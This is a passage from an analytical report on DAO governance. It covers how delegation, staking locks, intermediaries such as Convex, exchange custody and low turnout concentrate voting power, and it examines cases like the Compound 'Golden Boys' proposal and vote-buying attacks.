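The comparison could also understate the effect of delegation because it treats the top ten as a group. Suppose ten people own 9 percent of the tokens each and thousands of small holders own the remaining 10 percent. If nine of the ten delegate to the tenth, that person's share rises from 9 to 90 percent and the HHI from about 0.08 to 0.81, but the combined share of the ten largest voters stays close to 90 percent. A negligible gap therefore rules out a large shift of votes from small holders to the top ten, but not a large shift within the top ten.

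People who delegate differ from people who vote directly in wealth and probably in interest. The gap doesn't predict what would happen if a DAO abolished delegation, because some delegators would start voting directly and others would drop out.

Messias and Ide compare delegates with token holders and conclude that delegation amplifies the inequality of ownership, but their counts for Compound and Uniswap differ. At Compound, votes were more concentrated than tokens, since 19 accounts held half of the tokens and 13 delegates held half of the delegated votes. At Uniswap, no more than eight accounts held half of the tokens, while 16 delegates held half of the votes. The Uniswap result doesn't show that delegation spread power, however. Uniswap's treasury held 37 percent of all UNI, by Pahari and colleagues' estimate, and treasury tokens normally don't vote. Leaving them out of the delegate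 count makes votes look more dispersed than tokens, whatever the other holders do.

In June 2025, a single delegate held more than half of the delegated votes in ENS, whereas in March 2022 it took 18 delegates to make a majority. This delegate may be an account set up by ENS itself rather than a super-voter like those in the Pirate Party, since Pahari and colleagues report that ENS has allowed tokens from its treasury to register for voting.

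### The exception at 0x

Delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones in one DAO, 0x Protocol, which provides software for trading digital assets. It was also the only DAO in the study by Pahari and colleagues that let one account split its votes among several delegates. At Uniswap, an account has to assign its entire balance to one delegate, so an owner who wants to support three people must first divide the tokens among three accounts.

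It makes sense that splitting votes would reduce concentration, since a large owner who can pick ten delegates may create ten small ones instead of one large one. But 0x is a single case, and it could differ from the other DAOs in ways unrelated to splitting. Owners could also split their votes among the same few famous people, as in the two-name model when everyone's second choice is the same.

Pahari and colleagues recommend that DAOs allow splitting and let delegates pass votes on, so that exchanges can return votes to their customers, who could then delegate them further. Letting delegates pass votes on could undo some of the benefit of splitting, since chains of delegation concentrate votes even among people who start out equal.

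### Who delegates, and whom they choose

Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied delegation in 18 DAOs, using records of more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17 percent of the tokens. Smaller holders were more likely to delegate than larger ones, and the most popular delegates received a disproportionate share. More active voters also attracted more delegations, which suggests that people had some idea whom they were choosing.

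If small holders do most of the delegating, delegation can move many people's votes without moving much voting power. Ten thousand people with 20 tokens each can give a delegate 200,000 votes, but an investor with 15 million tokens still has 75 times as many. Hall and Miyazaki's finding therefore fits the small gaps that Pahari and colleagues measured in most DAOs. For the same reason, the few large holders who delegate can move more voting power than all the other delegating holders combined.

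One of those large holders is a16z, whose crypto arm published Hall's summary of the 18-DAO study. The firm invested early in Uniswap and received a large allocation of UNI. Its delegation program gave votes to student blockchain clubs at universities such as Stanford and Berkeley, and to several companies. Bongaerts and colleagues examined what happened to the delegated votes, using data on 48 Uniswap votes, 13 of which were binding. On average, the largest voter cast 46 percent of the votes, and the top two cast 65 percent.

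The researchers used a regression to predict how many votes each leading account would receive from others the next day. Accounts affiliated with a16z received far more than the rest. The reported advantage is between 2,689 and 3,548 times the votes of an unaffiliated account, but these multiples are unreliable. The higher one comes from treating e^12.779, which is about 355,000, as a percentage. Even a corrected multiple would mean little, because on a typical day most of the accounts had no delegated votes.

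The direction of the result is unsurprising, because the affiliates are the delegates in a16z's own program and the regression counts votes from a16z together with those from unrelated holders. It therefore can't measure how many other people chose a student club because of its connection with the firm.

How the affiliates voted is more informative. In the 11 binding votes that a16z took part in, an affiliate opposed the firm only once. Affiliates also submitted 36 percent of the binding proposals. Bongaerts and colleagues suggest that the program only made Uniswap look decentralized while a16z kept control. But they also report that leading voters unconnected to a16z agreed with each other about as often. Most proposals passed, so the affiliates may have approved what nearly everyone approved. The voting record is consistent with control by a16z but doesn't demonstrate it.

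The study also found that a 1 percent increase in an account's self-delegated votes went with a decrease of about 1.6 percent in the votes it received from others. The researchers infer that token holders prefer delegates who aren't large owners, because they value decentralization. But they don't rule out that some investors delegate their tokens to a second account of their own, which would appear in the data as a delegate with no tokens and many votes from "others".

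Accounts that had made proposals also received more delegated votes, which the researchers interpret as a reward for merit or reputation. The association was strongest for accounts that had submitted a binding proposal. But submitting one required 2.5 million votes at the time, and no account in the regression had more than about 60,000 of its own. These proposers generally needed large delegations to submit one, so the causation may run mostly from delegated votes to proposals.

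### Whether delegates share their delegators' interests

A delegate with many votes would be less of a concern if the token holders behind those votes wanted the same things as the delegate. To check this, Messias and Ide compared what people write on DAO forums with what their delegates do. They report in their abstract that delegations are "frequently misaligned" with the priorities that token holders express.

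The analysis doesn't support that claim. The researchers collected discussions from 14 forums and matched usernames with blockchain accounts, yielding 15,259 posts by 391 account holders. They used a language model to extract keywords from each post, then grouped people whose keywords had similar meanings. They describe five groups, interested mainly in finance, governance principles, lending and trading on the Arbitrum network, the running of ENS, and new ideas such as digital collectibles. Two of the groups may largely reflect which DAO a person belongs to. The reported sizes of four groups also add up to 391, so the fifth would have no members.

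This shows that forum participants care about different things. Measuring misalignment would require comparing each delegator with their delegate, and the paper reports no such comparison and no rate of mismatches. The matching also relied on delegate profiles on Tally, so the 391 people are mostly potential delegates, and we learn little from them about the ordinary holders who choose delegates. The Pirate Party data are better on this point because Kling and his co-authors could compare how members and their future delegates had voted. Whether DAO delegates represent their delegators' interests remains an open question.

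### When delegation could spread power

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) argue in *DAO Decentralization* that delegation tends to disperse votes when a large inactive holder has much of the voting power, whereas the studies so far treat it as either concentrating votes or leaving them as they were. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), a later paper on the same approach, repeats the argument. The approach treats voters with aligned interests as a single bloc, so an inactive owner with a large holding is one big bloc. If the owner's votes go to several people who decide independently, that bloc becomes several small ones.

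Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens, and one owner has 40 but never votes. The other owners all vote. One has 20 tokens, another has 10, and thirty have one each. The table gives each voter's share of the votes cast, counting people who always vote together as one voter.

| What the owner of 40 tokens does | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't vote | 33% | 0.147 |
| Splits the votes among eight new delegates who decide independently | 20% | 0.073 |
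| Splits them among eight new delegates who follow the owner's wishes | 40% | 0.213 |
| Gives them all to the owner of 20 tokens | 60% | 0.373 |

Delegation halves the HHI in the second row and more than doubles it in the last. The argument therefore works if the large owner would otherwise not have voted and divides the votes among delegates who don't take instructions or copy each other. Each condition is open to doubt in practice.

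Hall and Miyazaki found that small holders delegate more often, so large inactive owners aren't the typical delegators. But the exceptions can be large, such as the 12.5 million votes that Uniswap's treasury lent out, which come close to the case Austgen and colleagues have in mind. Delegated votes can also go unused. In March 2022, Uniswap's second-largest delegate had almost 12.8 million votes from a single address and, according to Fritsch and colleagues, had never voted.

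Dividing votes among delegates is awkward when each account can have only one, although a16z appears to have done this for its program by using several accounts. The result at 0x fits the theory.

The independence of delegates is the hardest condition to check. Bongaerts and colleagues reply that a16z was not an inactive owner, because it voted with its own tokens and its delegates nearly always agreed with it. The point about a16z's own votes is convincing. The delegates' agreement is weaker evidence, because unaffiliated voters agreed with each other about as often. It would take more contested proposals to distinguish independent delegates from obedient ones.

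Pahari and colleagues also mention the argument and respond that delegated power is more centralized in practice. Gitcoin shows that delegation can accompany much higher concentration, but the comparison doesn't refute the theory. It compares delegated votes with direct votes, while the theory is about token owners who wouldn't have voted at all.

Fritsch and colleagues calculated slightly lower Gini coefficients for delegates than for token holders in both ENS (0.908 against 0.977) and Uniswap (0.995 against 0.996). These differences do not confirm the theory either, because tiny accounts inflate the coefficient, and Uniswap had 306,580 holders but only 5,784 delegates.

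A proper test would follow the same DAOs before and after delegation became easier. Hall and Miyazaki did this for online hubs that help holders find delegates. They compared changes in DAOs that gained a hub with changes over the same period in DAOs that didn't, and estimated that hubs significantly increased both delegation and overall voting. This suggests that delegation can bring idle votes into use. The argument of Austgen and colleagues depends on a separate question, which is whether the additional votes went to many delegates or to the few who were already popular.

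## Staking and registration: how intermediaries come to hold the votes

Some token holders lose their votes without choosing a delegate. They deposit their tokens with a service that pays them a return, or leave them at an exchange, and the votes go with the tokens. One cause is that some DAOs require staking, where holders must lock their tokens for a period to gain votes. Without this security measure, a buyer can acquire tokens for a single decision and sell them right afterward.

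### Buying votes for one decision

*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme at Indexed Finance, a portfolio service in decline since a hack in 2021. On November 16, 2023, an attacker bought the DAO's tokens, proposed taking control of its remaining assets, voted yes and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. Other voters narrowly defeated the proposal after a founder raised the alarm. Six days later, someone else bought enough tokens to win. By then, members had put up their own proposal, which would have taken effect first and made the assets permanently inaccessible to everyone. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the second attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

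Other buyers succeeded. In September 2021, one bought 4 percent of Yuan Finance's tokens, passed a proposal that gave the buyer control, and took about $280,000.

Fixing everyone's voting weight when a vote opens, as Uniswap does, doesn't stop someone from buying tokens just to vote, because they need to hold the tokens only at that moment.

Pahari and colleagues count 10 purchases of this kind among the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected. Feichtinger and colleagues count 14, but their category is broader and includes cases involving borrowed tokens and large owners who suddenly become active. Both attempts on Indexed Finance failed, so Pahari and colleagues overstate when they describe the buyers as stealing entire treasuries.

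None of the DAOs with staking in Pahari and colleagues' sample has suffered a purchase attack. This fits the theory, but the sample contains only large DAOs that had voted recently, and buyers have often targeted nearly dormant ones. Staking also hasn't protected Curve, an exchange for digital currencies with stable prices, from every kind of manipulation. In November 2021, a project called Mochi Inu gained outsized influence over Curve's votes, until an emergency committee cut off Mochi Inu's rewards.

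Suppose the tokens needed to win a vote cost $400,000 and the treasury holds $300,000 in other assets. A buyer who takes the treasury and sells the tokens before their price reacts loses little more than trading fees and keeps nearly all of the $300,000. If the tokens are locked and become worthless after the theft, the buyer loses $100,000 overall, but with $1 million in the treasury, the buyer would still gain $600,000. Pahari and colleagues call attacks on staking DAOs economically infeasible, but that is true only while the tokens needed to win are worth more than what the attacker can take, which isn't always the case. In March 2024, the treasury of Ampleforth, which doesn't require staking, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes, even without counting Ampleforth's own tokens.

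### Unlock delays and time-weighted locks

With an unlock delay, votes depend only on the number of tokens staked. Holders can withdraw their tokens at any time, but they must announce it and then wait, typically for one or two weeks, without voting. An attacker would therefore still own the tokens when the market learned of the attack. Six of the 48 DAOs use only this form.

Nine use only time-weighted locks, in which holders choose how long to lock their tokens and get more votes for a longer lock. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, give the formula that Curve introduced:

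w = a × t / T

At Curve, voting weight equals the number of tokens locked, multiplied by the length of the lock and divided by the longest lock allowed, which is four years (208 weeks). The shortest lock is one week, so someone who locks for one week needs 208 times as many tokens as someone who locks for four years to get the same weight.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the weight also falls linearly as the lock runs down, so t is the time remaining. The table shows three holders under Curve's rules.

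| Holder | Votes at the start | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, locked for four years | 1,000 | 875 | 750 | 500 |
| 4,000 tokens, locked for one year | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens, lock constantly extended to four years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The holder of 4,000 tokens has invested four times as much as either of the others but has no votes left after a year. The holder who keeps extending the lock still has full weight but never gets the tokens back.

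Time-weighted locks thus deter buyers who want to leave quickly but favor patient owners, including those who want control. In August 2020, around the time of Curve's first vote, its founder Michael Egorov held 71 percent of the voting power, according to FXStreet's *Curve Finance founder ends up with 71% of the voting power* (2020). He said he had wanted to stop Yearn Finance, a service that invests tokens for its customers, from dominating the DAO. The Defiant reported that at Balancer, another exchange, a large holder known as Humpy amassed 35 percent of the locked votes within months of the system's introduction.

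### How a four-year lock creates an intermediary

Locking CRV, Curve's token, gives holders votes and a share of the DAO's profits in proportion to their voting weight. Every week, voters also decide how to divide newly created CRV among the pools of assets that people have deposited for trading. Many voters have deposits in those pools and can direct the new tokens to their own pool.

Suppose Ines owns 1,000 CRV and wants the largest possible payout. She has to lock her tokens for four years and keep extending the lock, so she can't sell them if she needs money or the price begins to fall. She can instead deposit them with Convex Finance, a service built on top of Curve, and receive 1,000 substitute tokens called cvxCRV, which she can sell at any time. Convex adds her CRV to its own lock, keeps renewing it, and passes on her share of the profits minus a fee.

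But she can't exchange it back for CRV at Convex, so she has to find a buyer, often at a large discount. The original tokens stay locked under Convex's name, and Curve's software gives the votes to whoever holds the lock. According to Convex Finance's *Voting and Gauge Weights*, these votes pass to people who have locked CVX, Convex's own token. Unless Ines also locks CVX, she has no say over the votes from her CRV.

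With delegation, a Uniswap holder who dislikes a delegate can take the votes back before the next proposal. But if Ines dislikes how Convex votes, she can only sell her cvxCRV to someone else, and Convex keeps all the votes it has gained from deposits.

Pahari and colleagues found that intermediaries held around half or more of the votes in four DAOs that use time-weighted locks and pay out profits in proportion to votes.

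| DAO | Longest lock | Largest intermediary reported | Its share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |

Balancer had the shortest lock and the largest intermediary, so the length of the lock can't be the whole explanation. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of lock length from other influences, such as how much each DAO paid out.

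The time-weighted formula also magnifies an intermediary's share. By Lloyd and colleagues' count, Convex owned 45 percent of all locked CRV in March 2023, and the average lock had 181 weeks left. If Convex kept all its tokens at the maximum of 208 weeks, they gave it about 52 percent of the votes. Lloyd and colleagues read the long average lock as a sign of commitment among holders, but it is fairly weak evidence of how long they intended to stay, because many of the people behind those locks, like Ines, could sell their substitute tokens at any time.

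### What a 53 percent share means at Curve

On ordinary proposals, Convex splits its votes at Curve in the same proportion as its own holders' votes. If holders vote 60 percent of the locked CVX for yes and 40 percent for no, Convex's votes at Curve are divided the same way. Curve's records therefore show many voters with different views as a single majority holder. Proposals about adding new pools drew votes from an average of 24 accounts at Curve, one of which might be Convex, and an average of 77 inside Convex.

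CVX holders decide how Convex votes, even though CRV owners' tokens produce those votes. An even smaller group has administrative control. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance* (2026) reports that any three of five key holders can make changes such as adjusting fees within fixed limits.

*Designing a Token Economy* (2026) ranks Curve's voting power as more widely distributed than Uniswap's, though still concentrated. That is hard to reconcile with Convex's contract alone holding 53 percent of Curve's votes, when Feichtinger and colleagues found that it took 16 delegates to reach half of Uniswap's delegated votes in March 2024. *Designing a Token Economy* notes that its measures don't fully capture delegation or influence outside the blockchain. Counting the voters behind Convex separately would make Curve look less concentrated, though probably not by enough to settle the comparison.

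A vote in December 2025 shows that intermediaries can decide important questions. Egorov asked the DAO for 17.4 million CRV, worth about $6.2 million, for the company that develops Curve's software. Voters rejected the grant by 54.5 to 45.5 percent. According to The Defiant's *Curve DAO Rejects $6.2 Million Swiss Stake Funding Proposal*, accounts linked to Convex and Yearn cast nearly 90 percent of the votes against it, or almost half of all votes. Without them the grant would have passed easily, so two services built on top of Curve could overrule nearly everyone else who voted. Some people would still welcome the result, since the intermediaries refused money to a powerful founder whose earlier request had passed with nearly 91 percent of the vote.

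Intermediaries also weaken the lock as a filter against short-term interests. CVX holders lock their tokens for 16 weeks, compared with up to four years at Curve. And a market called Votium pays them, in what everyone involved openly calls bribes, to send new CRV to particular pools. Lloyd and colleagues examined what Frax, which issues a digital currency, spent on votes for its own pools up to February 2023:

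- Locking CRV directly cost 5.1 cents per vote, although the totals in the paper work out at about 3.6 cents.
- Locking CVX to vote through Convex cost 2.2 cents per vote.
- Paying bribes through Votium cost 1.5 cents per vote and required no lock at all.

Frax held only 0.1 percent of Curve's locked votes directly but spent more than $100 million on bribes. Comparing the cost of bribes with the cost of locking makes bribes look cheaper than they are, because Frax can sell its tokens when the locks expire but never gets a bribe back. Direct locking also started later, so its cost was spread over fewer votes. Even so, an organization that wanted influence for two weeks could pay bribes instead of making the long commitment that locking was meant to require.

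From early 2022, each pool's share of the bribes almost perfectly matched its share of the votes at Convex (correlation 0.99). Lloyd and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the bribes caused the votes, since some voters had deposits in the same pools and might have supported them anyway. But a match this close would be surprising if the money made no difference.

### Registration and the votes that nobody uses

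Most DAOs require some form of registration before holders can vote with their tokens, even if they don't require staking. At Uniswap, holders register their tokens by delegating them. Registration can keep out tokens that shouldn't be used to vote, such as those in the treasury or those that employees haven't fully earned yet, but five of the 48 DAOs had let unearned tokens be registered.

Across the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered an average of 21 percent of outstanding tokens (those fully owned by someone outside the treasury). Only four DAOs had more than half of their outstanding tokens registered, and two of those register tokens automatically. Low registration increases the power of those who do register. In a DAO with average registration, someone who registered 10 percent of outstanding tokens would have 48 percent of the registered votes.

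Pahari and colleagues conclude that registration disenfranchises legitimate owners. It surely stops some people from voting, but many may not register because they have no interest in voting. Figures that Feichtinger and colleagues collected in March 2024 suggest this. Over the last five votes at each DAO, an average of 4.1 percent of all tokens took part at Lido, a staking service whose DAO doesn't require registration, compared with 5.0 percent at Uniswap, which does. Two DAOs are too few to settle the question, but abolishing registration doesn't seem to guarantee higher turnout.

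Registration creates a weakness that apathy alone doesn't, because holders have to register before voting begins. Someone who learns of an attack on the second day of a vote can't use unregistered tokens to stop it. Registration without staking can therefore make the purchase attack cheaper, since an attacker who wants a guaranteed win needs to outnumber only the tokens already registered, rather than acquire more than half of all tokens in circulation. In six of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, at least one account held more tokens than everybody had delegated in total. The owner of such an account could have delegated to themselves, made a proposal and won.

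Identity checks have very different effects depending on when they happen. Goldfinch lets anyone own its tokens but requires identification to vote, and holders had registered only 0.43 percent of the tokens. Nexus Mutual requires identification to own tokens at all, so holders don't face another obstacle when they want to vote, and 72 percent of its tokens were registered.

### Whether an exchange may vote with its customers' tokens

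Exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens. Centralized exchanges, companies that keep tokens for their customers, held an average of more than 10 percent of outstanding tokens. Lending services and exchanges that run as software held another 3.5 percent. In 14 of the 36 DAOs with registration, these exchanges and lending services together held more tokens than owners had registered to vote. These figures are minimums because the list of exchange accounts was incomplete.

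In October 2022, Binance, the largest centralized exchange, became the second-largest delegate at Uniswap when about 13 million UNI were delegated to its account. This gave it 5.9 percent of the voting power, just behind a16z's 6.7 percent, though it hadn't voted on anything. Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, pointed out that the tokens "technically" belonged to Binance's customers, as CoinDesk reported in *Binance Becomes Second-Largest Voting Entity on Uniswap DAO* (2022).

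Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, replied that this was an accident and that Binance doesn't vote with customers' tokens. The Block's *Binance didn't intend to delegate 13 million UNI tokens, says CEO* (2022) explains how it could have happened. Once an account has delegated its tokens, Uniswap's software automatically delegates any that arrive later, and Binance had moved UNI into such an account. Adams confirmed that the software works this way. However, in CoinDesk's *Binance Denies Allegations It Intends to Use Users' Uniswap Tokens for Voting* (2022), a spokesperson put the transfer at about 4.6 million UNI, which by itself doesn't account for the full 13 million. Binance withdrew the registration after a public outcry.

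Whether or not it was an accident, the case shows that an exchange can acquire a large vote without buying tokens and without its customers deciding anything. Blockworks' *Binance Unintentionally Delegated 13.2 Million UNI Tokens* quotes Adams suggesting an alternative, that letting Binance's customers vote with their own tokens "could be powerful."

Lido has no registration that Binance could withdraw. Binance is the largest holder of Lido's tokens, and Pahari and colleagues write that it could guarantee the outcome of any vote. That power probably depends on low turnout. In March 2024 the ten largest accounts were needed to make up half of all Lido tokens, so Binance is unlikely to hold a majority. It might decide a vote in which 4 percent of tokens are cast, but other owners could outvote it if enough of them voted.

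Whether Binance should be allowed to vote depends partly on who owns the tokens. If an exchange is only a custodian, like a stockbroker, it seems wrong for it to vote with customers' tokens without asking them. The law is less clear about crypto exchanges than about brokers. In the bankruptcies of Celsius and FTX, two companies that held customers' tokens, depositors counted as unsecured creditors, as if they had lent their tokens to the company. On that view, the exchange owns the tokens and could claim the votes too.

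Pahari and colleagues treat legal ownership as the central question and argue that exchanges should be able to vote if the law recognizes them as owners. But a bankruptcy court's ruling on ownership doesn't settle who should vote, because an exchange that legally owns the tokens still has a conflict of interest. An exchange that owes its customers 13 million UNI has to return 13 million UNI whatever happens to the price, so a harmful decision costs the customers more than the exchange. The exchange might also compete with the DAO it votes in, as Binance competes with Uniswap.

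### When the vote and the return can be separated

Balancer provides a rough test of what sustains intermediaries. In April 2026, danielmk, 0xDanko and colleagues proposed in *BAL Tokenomics Revamp* to stop paying holders for locking their tokens, arguing that Aura and Humpy had "captured" the DAO's votes. The proposal also gave day-to-day decisions to a core team, so it didn't simply return power to ordinary holders. Aura had enough votes to block it, but 54.2 percent of the votes among Aura's own holders favored it. The proposal passed at Balancer with 54.5 percent, according to DefiLlama's *Balancer*, and in May voters approved a switch to one vote per token. According to *1-BAL-1-Vote Reconfiguration*, locked tokens now count in full, however little time their locks have left. Aura's 65 percent share therefore applies to the old system.

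In *Orderly Protocol Wind-Down and Treasury Redemption for Aura*, 0xMaha and Fry responded to Balancer's plan by proposing to close Aura and return its assets. They wrote that Aura had no core purpose without the lock and its rewards. Aura's income had already been falling, partly because of a hack at Balancer, so the end of the payouts may only have hastened its closure. But Aura earned its income by collecting those payouts, so it makes sense that it would close once they ended.

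Intermediaries can gather votes in this way only if one party can take a token's vote while another keeps its financial return. Ines gives up her votes at Curve because she keeps the payouts and can still sell her position. A Binance customer gives up the vote but still gains when the price of UNI rises. Holders can also give up their votes without locking their tokens. Paladin Lending lets them rent out their votes for a fee and keep their tokens, though Feichtinger and colleagues found its pools too small to support an attack on their own. If the return went only to people who cast their own votes, or if holding a vote brought no return, these services would have little to offer in exchange for votes.

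## From a large share of votes to control of the outcome

A delegate with 51 percent of the votes can win every majority decision, while one with 49 percent could lose all of them. With less than half the votes, a delegate's control depends on how the other votes split and who turns up. If two delegates have 49 percent each and a third has 2 percent, any two of the three make a majority, so the smallest has as much power as either of the others.

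### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of voters who might support a proposal. A voter is decisive in a combination if the proposal passes with that voter and fails without them. If voter i is decisive in ηᵢ combinations, the index is:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼ

The five delegates in the earlier example hold 42, 20, 15, 12 and 11 percent of the votes. For each delegate, there are 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes among the other four. Under simple majority, the largest delegate needs only one ally, since even 42 + 11 makes 53. The others can pass a proposal without her only if all four agree, because any three of them have at most 47 percent. So her vote is decisive in 14 of the 16 combinations, all except the one where nobody else supports the proposal and the one where everybody does.

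The delegate with 20 percent is decisive in only two combinations, when the only other supporter is the largest delegate and when the other supporters are the three smaller ones. The delegates with 15, 12 and 11 percent are also decisive in two each, for the same reason. Of the 22 decisive votes in total, the largest delegate has 14, or 64 percent.

Zhang and Grossi use a version of the index that divides by the 16 combinations instead of the 22 decisive votes. It gives the largest delegate 14/16, or 88 percent, which is her chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes by coin flip. Both versions are correct, but their figures can't be compared with each other.

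Delegates' power can stay the same when their vote shares change. If the five shares were 49, 18, 13, 11 and 9 percent, the HHI would rise from 0.265 to 0.310, but each delegate would be decisive as often as before. If the largest delegate then gained another two points, she would have a majority, and her power index would jump to 100 percent.

The table shows what happens if proposals need two thirds of the votes.

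| Share of votes | Decisive, simple majority | Index | Decisive, two thirds | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 14 | 64% | 10 | 45% |
| 20% | 2 | 9% | 4 | 18% |
| 15% | 2 | 9% | 4 | 18% |
| 12% | 2 | 9% | 2 | 9% |
| 11% | 2 | 9% | 2 | 9% |

The two-thirds rule gives the largest delegate a veto, because the other four have only 58 percent of the votes between them. Under simple majority, they could outvote her if they all agreed. The higher threshold also makes it harder for her to pass proposals. Her index combines both kinds of power and falls by almost a third, so she seems weaker even though she has gained a veto. A body that wants to limit its largest voter has to decide whether it is more worried about that voter passing proposals or blocking them.

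### What happens when voters stay away

If the delegates with 12 and 11 percent don't vote, the largest delegate has 42 of the remaining 77 points, or 55 percent, and wins alone. In general, a voter with a share s of the votes has a majority whenever less than s / (1 − s) of the other votes are cast. That threshold is 72 percent for a voter with a 42 percent share and 11 percent for a voter with a 10 percent share.

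Turnout in DAOs is often low enough for a small share of tokens to decide a vote. Madhwal and colleagues averaged the votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals in each DAO and divided by the total supply of tokens. The median across DAOs was 4.3 percent. At that turnout, someone casting 2.2 percent of all tokens would have a majority. Turnout among eligible tokens is higher than 4.3 percent, because total supply includes tokens that normally can't be voted, such as those in the treasury. But 2.2 percent of all tokens would still be a majority unless more owners of eligible tokens voted.

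One delegate can often meet a DAO's quorum alone, even though a quorum is meant to prevent decisions by too few votes. Madhwal and colleagues ranked the delegates in each DAO by voting power and counted how many it would take to reach the quorum. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegates could reach it at all (63 percent), the largest delegate could do so alone. The proportion was almost the same among DAOs that had recently held a vote (14 of 23).

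In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total of all delegated votes, so no proposal could pass until holders delegated more. With these included, one delegate could meet the quorum in about half of the DAOs (24 of 49). These 11 DAOs also show that simply raising the quorum can leave an organization unable to decide anything.

A delegate who can meet a quorum alone may still be unable to pass a proposal. Suppose a DAO has 100 million delegated votes and a quorum of 40 million, and its largest delegate has 42 million. She can meet the quorum alone, but if all the others vote no, she loses by 58 million to 42 million. Without their support, she wins only if they cast fewer than 42 million votes against her. Some DAOs also require more than a simple majority.

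The outcome also depends on which votes count toward the quorum. Uniswap and Compound count only votes in favor. Where votes against count as well, opponents can accidentally help a proposal pass. With 30 million votes for, 20 million against and a quorum of 40 million, a proposal passes, but it would have failed if its opponents had not voted.

### The Golden Boys at Compound

Compound, the lending service, is one of the less concentrated DAOs, but in 2024 a group called the Golden Boys came close to taking a large part of its treasury. Humpy, the large holder from Balancer, led the group. The group asked three times for COMP, Compound's token, to put into goldCOMP, an investment vault that it ran.

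The group made its first attempt in May, when it requested 92,000 COMP. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that a few days earlier, the proposal's author had received more than 228,000 delegated votes from five accounts whose tokens came from the exchange Bybit. The group then controlled 325,333 votes, or 81 percent of the 400,000 it needed for a quorum. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which Compound pays for security advice, warned other members about the accounts. Opponents cast 88 percent of nearly 807,000 votes, and Humpy withdrew the proposal.

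The group tried again on July 15. Tally's voting record, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), shows 118,530 votes for and 578,660 against. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that this attempt was bait to find out how many votes the opposition could gather. The supporters cast far fewer votes than the group had reportedly controlled in May, which is consistent with that theory but doesn't prove it.

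Nine days later the group asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Voting ran from Thursday night to Sunday, and the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. ForkLog's *Compound Community Suspects Governance Attack* reports that only 57 accounts voted. Opponents cast 55,000 more votes than the week before but lost by fewer than 49,000.

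If all the votes that Lewellen had flagged in May went to the proposal, as alextnetto.eth and colleagues assume, they decided the outcome. Without them, the proposal would have had about 357,000 votes, fewer than its opponents and too few for a quorum. Turnout was about 13 percent of all COMP, roughly three times the median that Madhwal and colleagues found, but the winning side had just under 7 percent of the supply. Other large owners, such as exchanges and venture capital firms, hadn't delegated their tokens, for reasons ranging from legal compliance to apathy.

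Voters may also have misjudged how much COMP they were approving. The proposal text on Tally describes the 499,000 COMP as earning interest on 5 percent of the treasury's idle COMP, the same words the group had used in May for 92,000 COMP. If 92,000 was 5 percent, then 499,000 was about 27 percent, close to the quarter of the treasury that Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* reports.

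Winning would have given the Golden Boys votes as well as money to invest. They could choose who voted with the tokens in their vault, so the treasury's COMP would have raised their voting power from about 6 to 11 percent of the supply. They would have had 1.1 million votes, and no proposal had drawn a million in favor since December 2022. Compound would also have needed the group's cooperation to get the tokens back.

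Opponents' one quick way to respond was to propose changing who controlled the contract that carries out Compound's decisions, and a delegate called Arr00 did so within an hour of the result. Compound's software fixes everyone's voting weight on a proposal about 44 hours after it is submitted, and an approved proposal has to wait 48 hours before taking effect. The weights for Arr00's proposal would therefore be fixed about three hours before the Golden Boys could start voting with the treasury's tokens.

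The two sides settled before that happened. Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered to pay 30 percent of the DAO's existing and future reserves each year to people who staked COMP if Humpy canceled the proposal. The Defiant's *Compound Agrees to Distribute 30% of Reserves to COMP Stakers* quotes Colligan as saying that this addressed "the stated interests of Humpy". Reynolds (2024) reported for CoinDesk that Humpy missed the deadline but wrote that he "fully approves" the idea. Tally now lists the proposal as canceled. The payments were to go to all stakers, not only Humpy's group, but the group obtained a promise of income for COMP holders that it probably couldn't have won without the threat.

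Humpy called the accusations of an attack unfounded and said the proposal was simply for an investment. Lewellen thought the group was acting in bad faith. His employer, OpenZeppelin, later listed the case under "Governance Attack Prevention" in *Strengthening DeFi*, a review of its work for Compound. "Prevention" overstates what happened, since the proposal passed and its sponsor gave it up only after a negotiation.

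### When a large owner would harm a DAO

The Compound vote shows that a group with a modest share can win, but a single case can't tell us whether concentrated votes generally do harm. In a model published in *Management Science*, Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, work out when a large owner would want to do damage. The owner has a fraction y of all tokens and would gain a private benefit B from a proposal that makes everyone's tokens less valuable. All other owners oppose it, so the large owner must buy enough tokens to reach half of the votes. Buying pushes up the price, and the extra cost grows with the square of the amount bought. If we leave out the cost of selling the tokens afterward, an owner with less than half of the tokens goes ahead when:

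B > L × y + k × (½ − y)²

L is the total value that the proposal destroys, and k is larger when tokens are harder to buy. An owner who already has half doesn't need to buy anything, so the last term drops out. The table assumes that L is $10 million and k is $100 million.

| Owner's share | Loss on own tokens | Extra cost of buying votes | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $16 million | $17 million |
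| 30% | $3 million | $4 million | $7 million |
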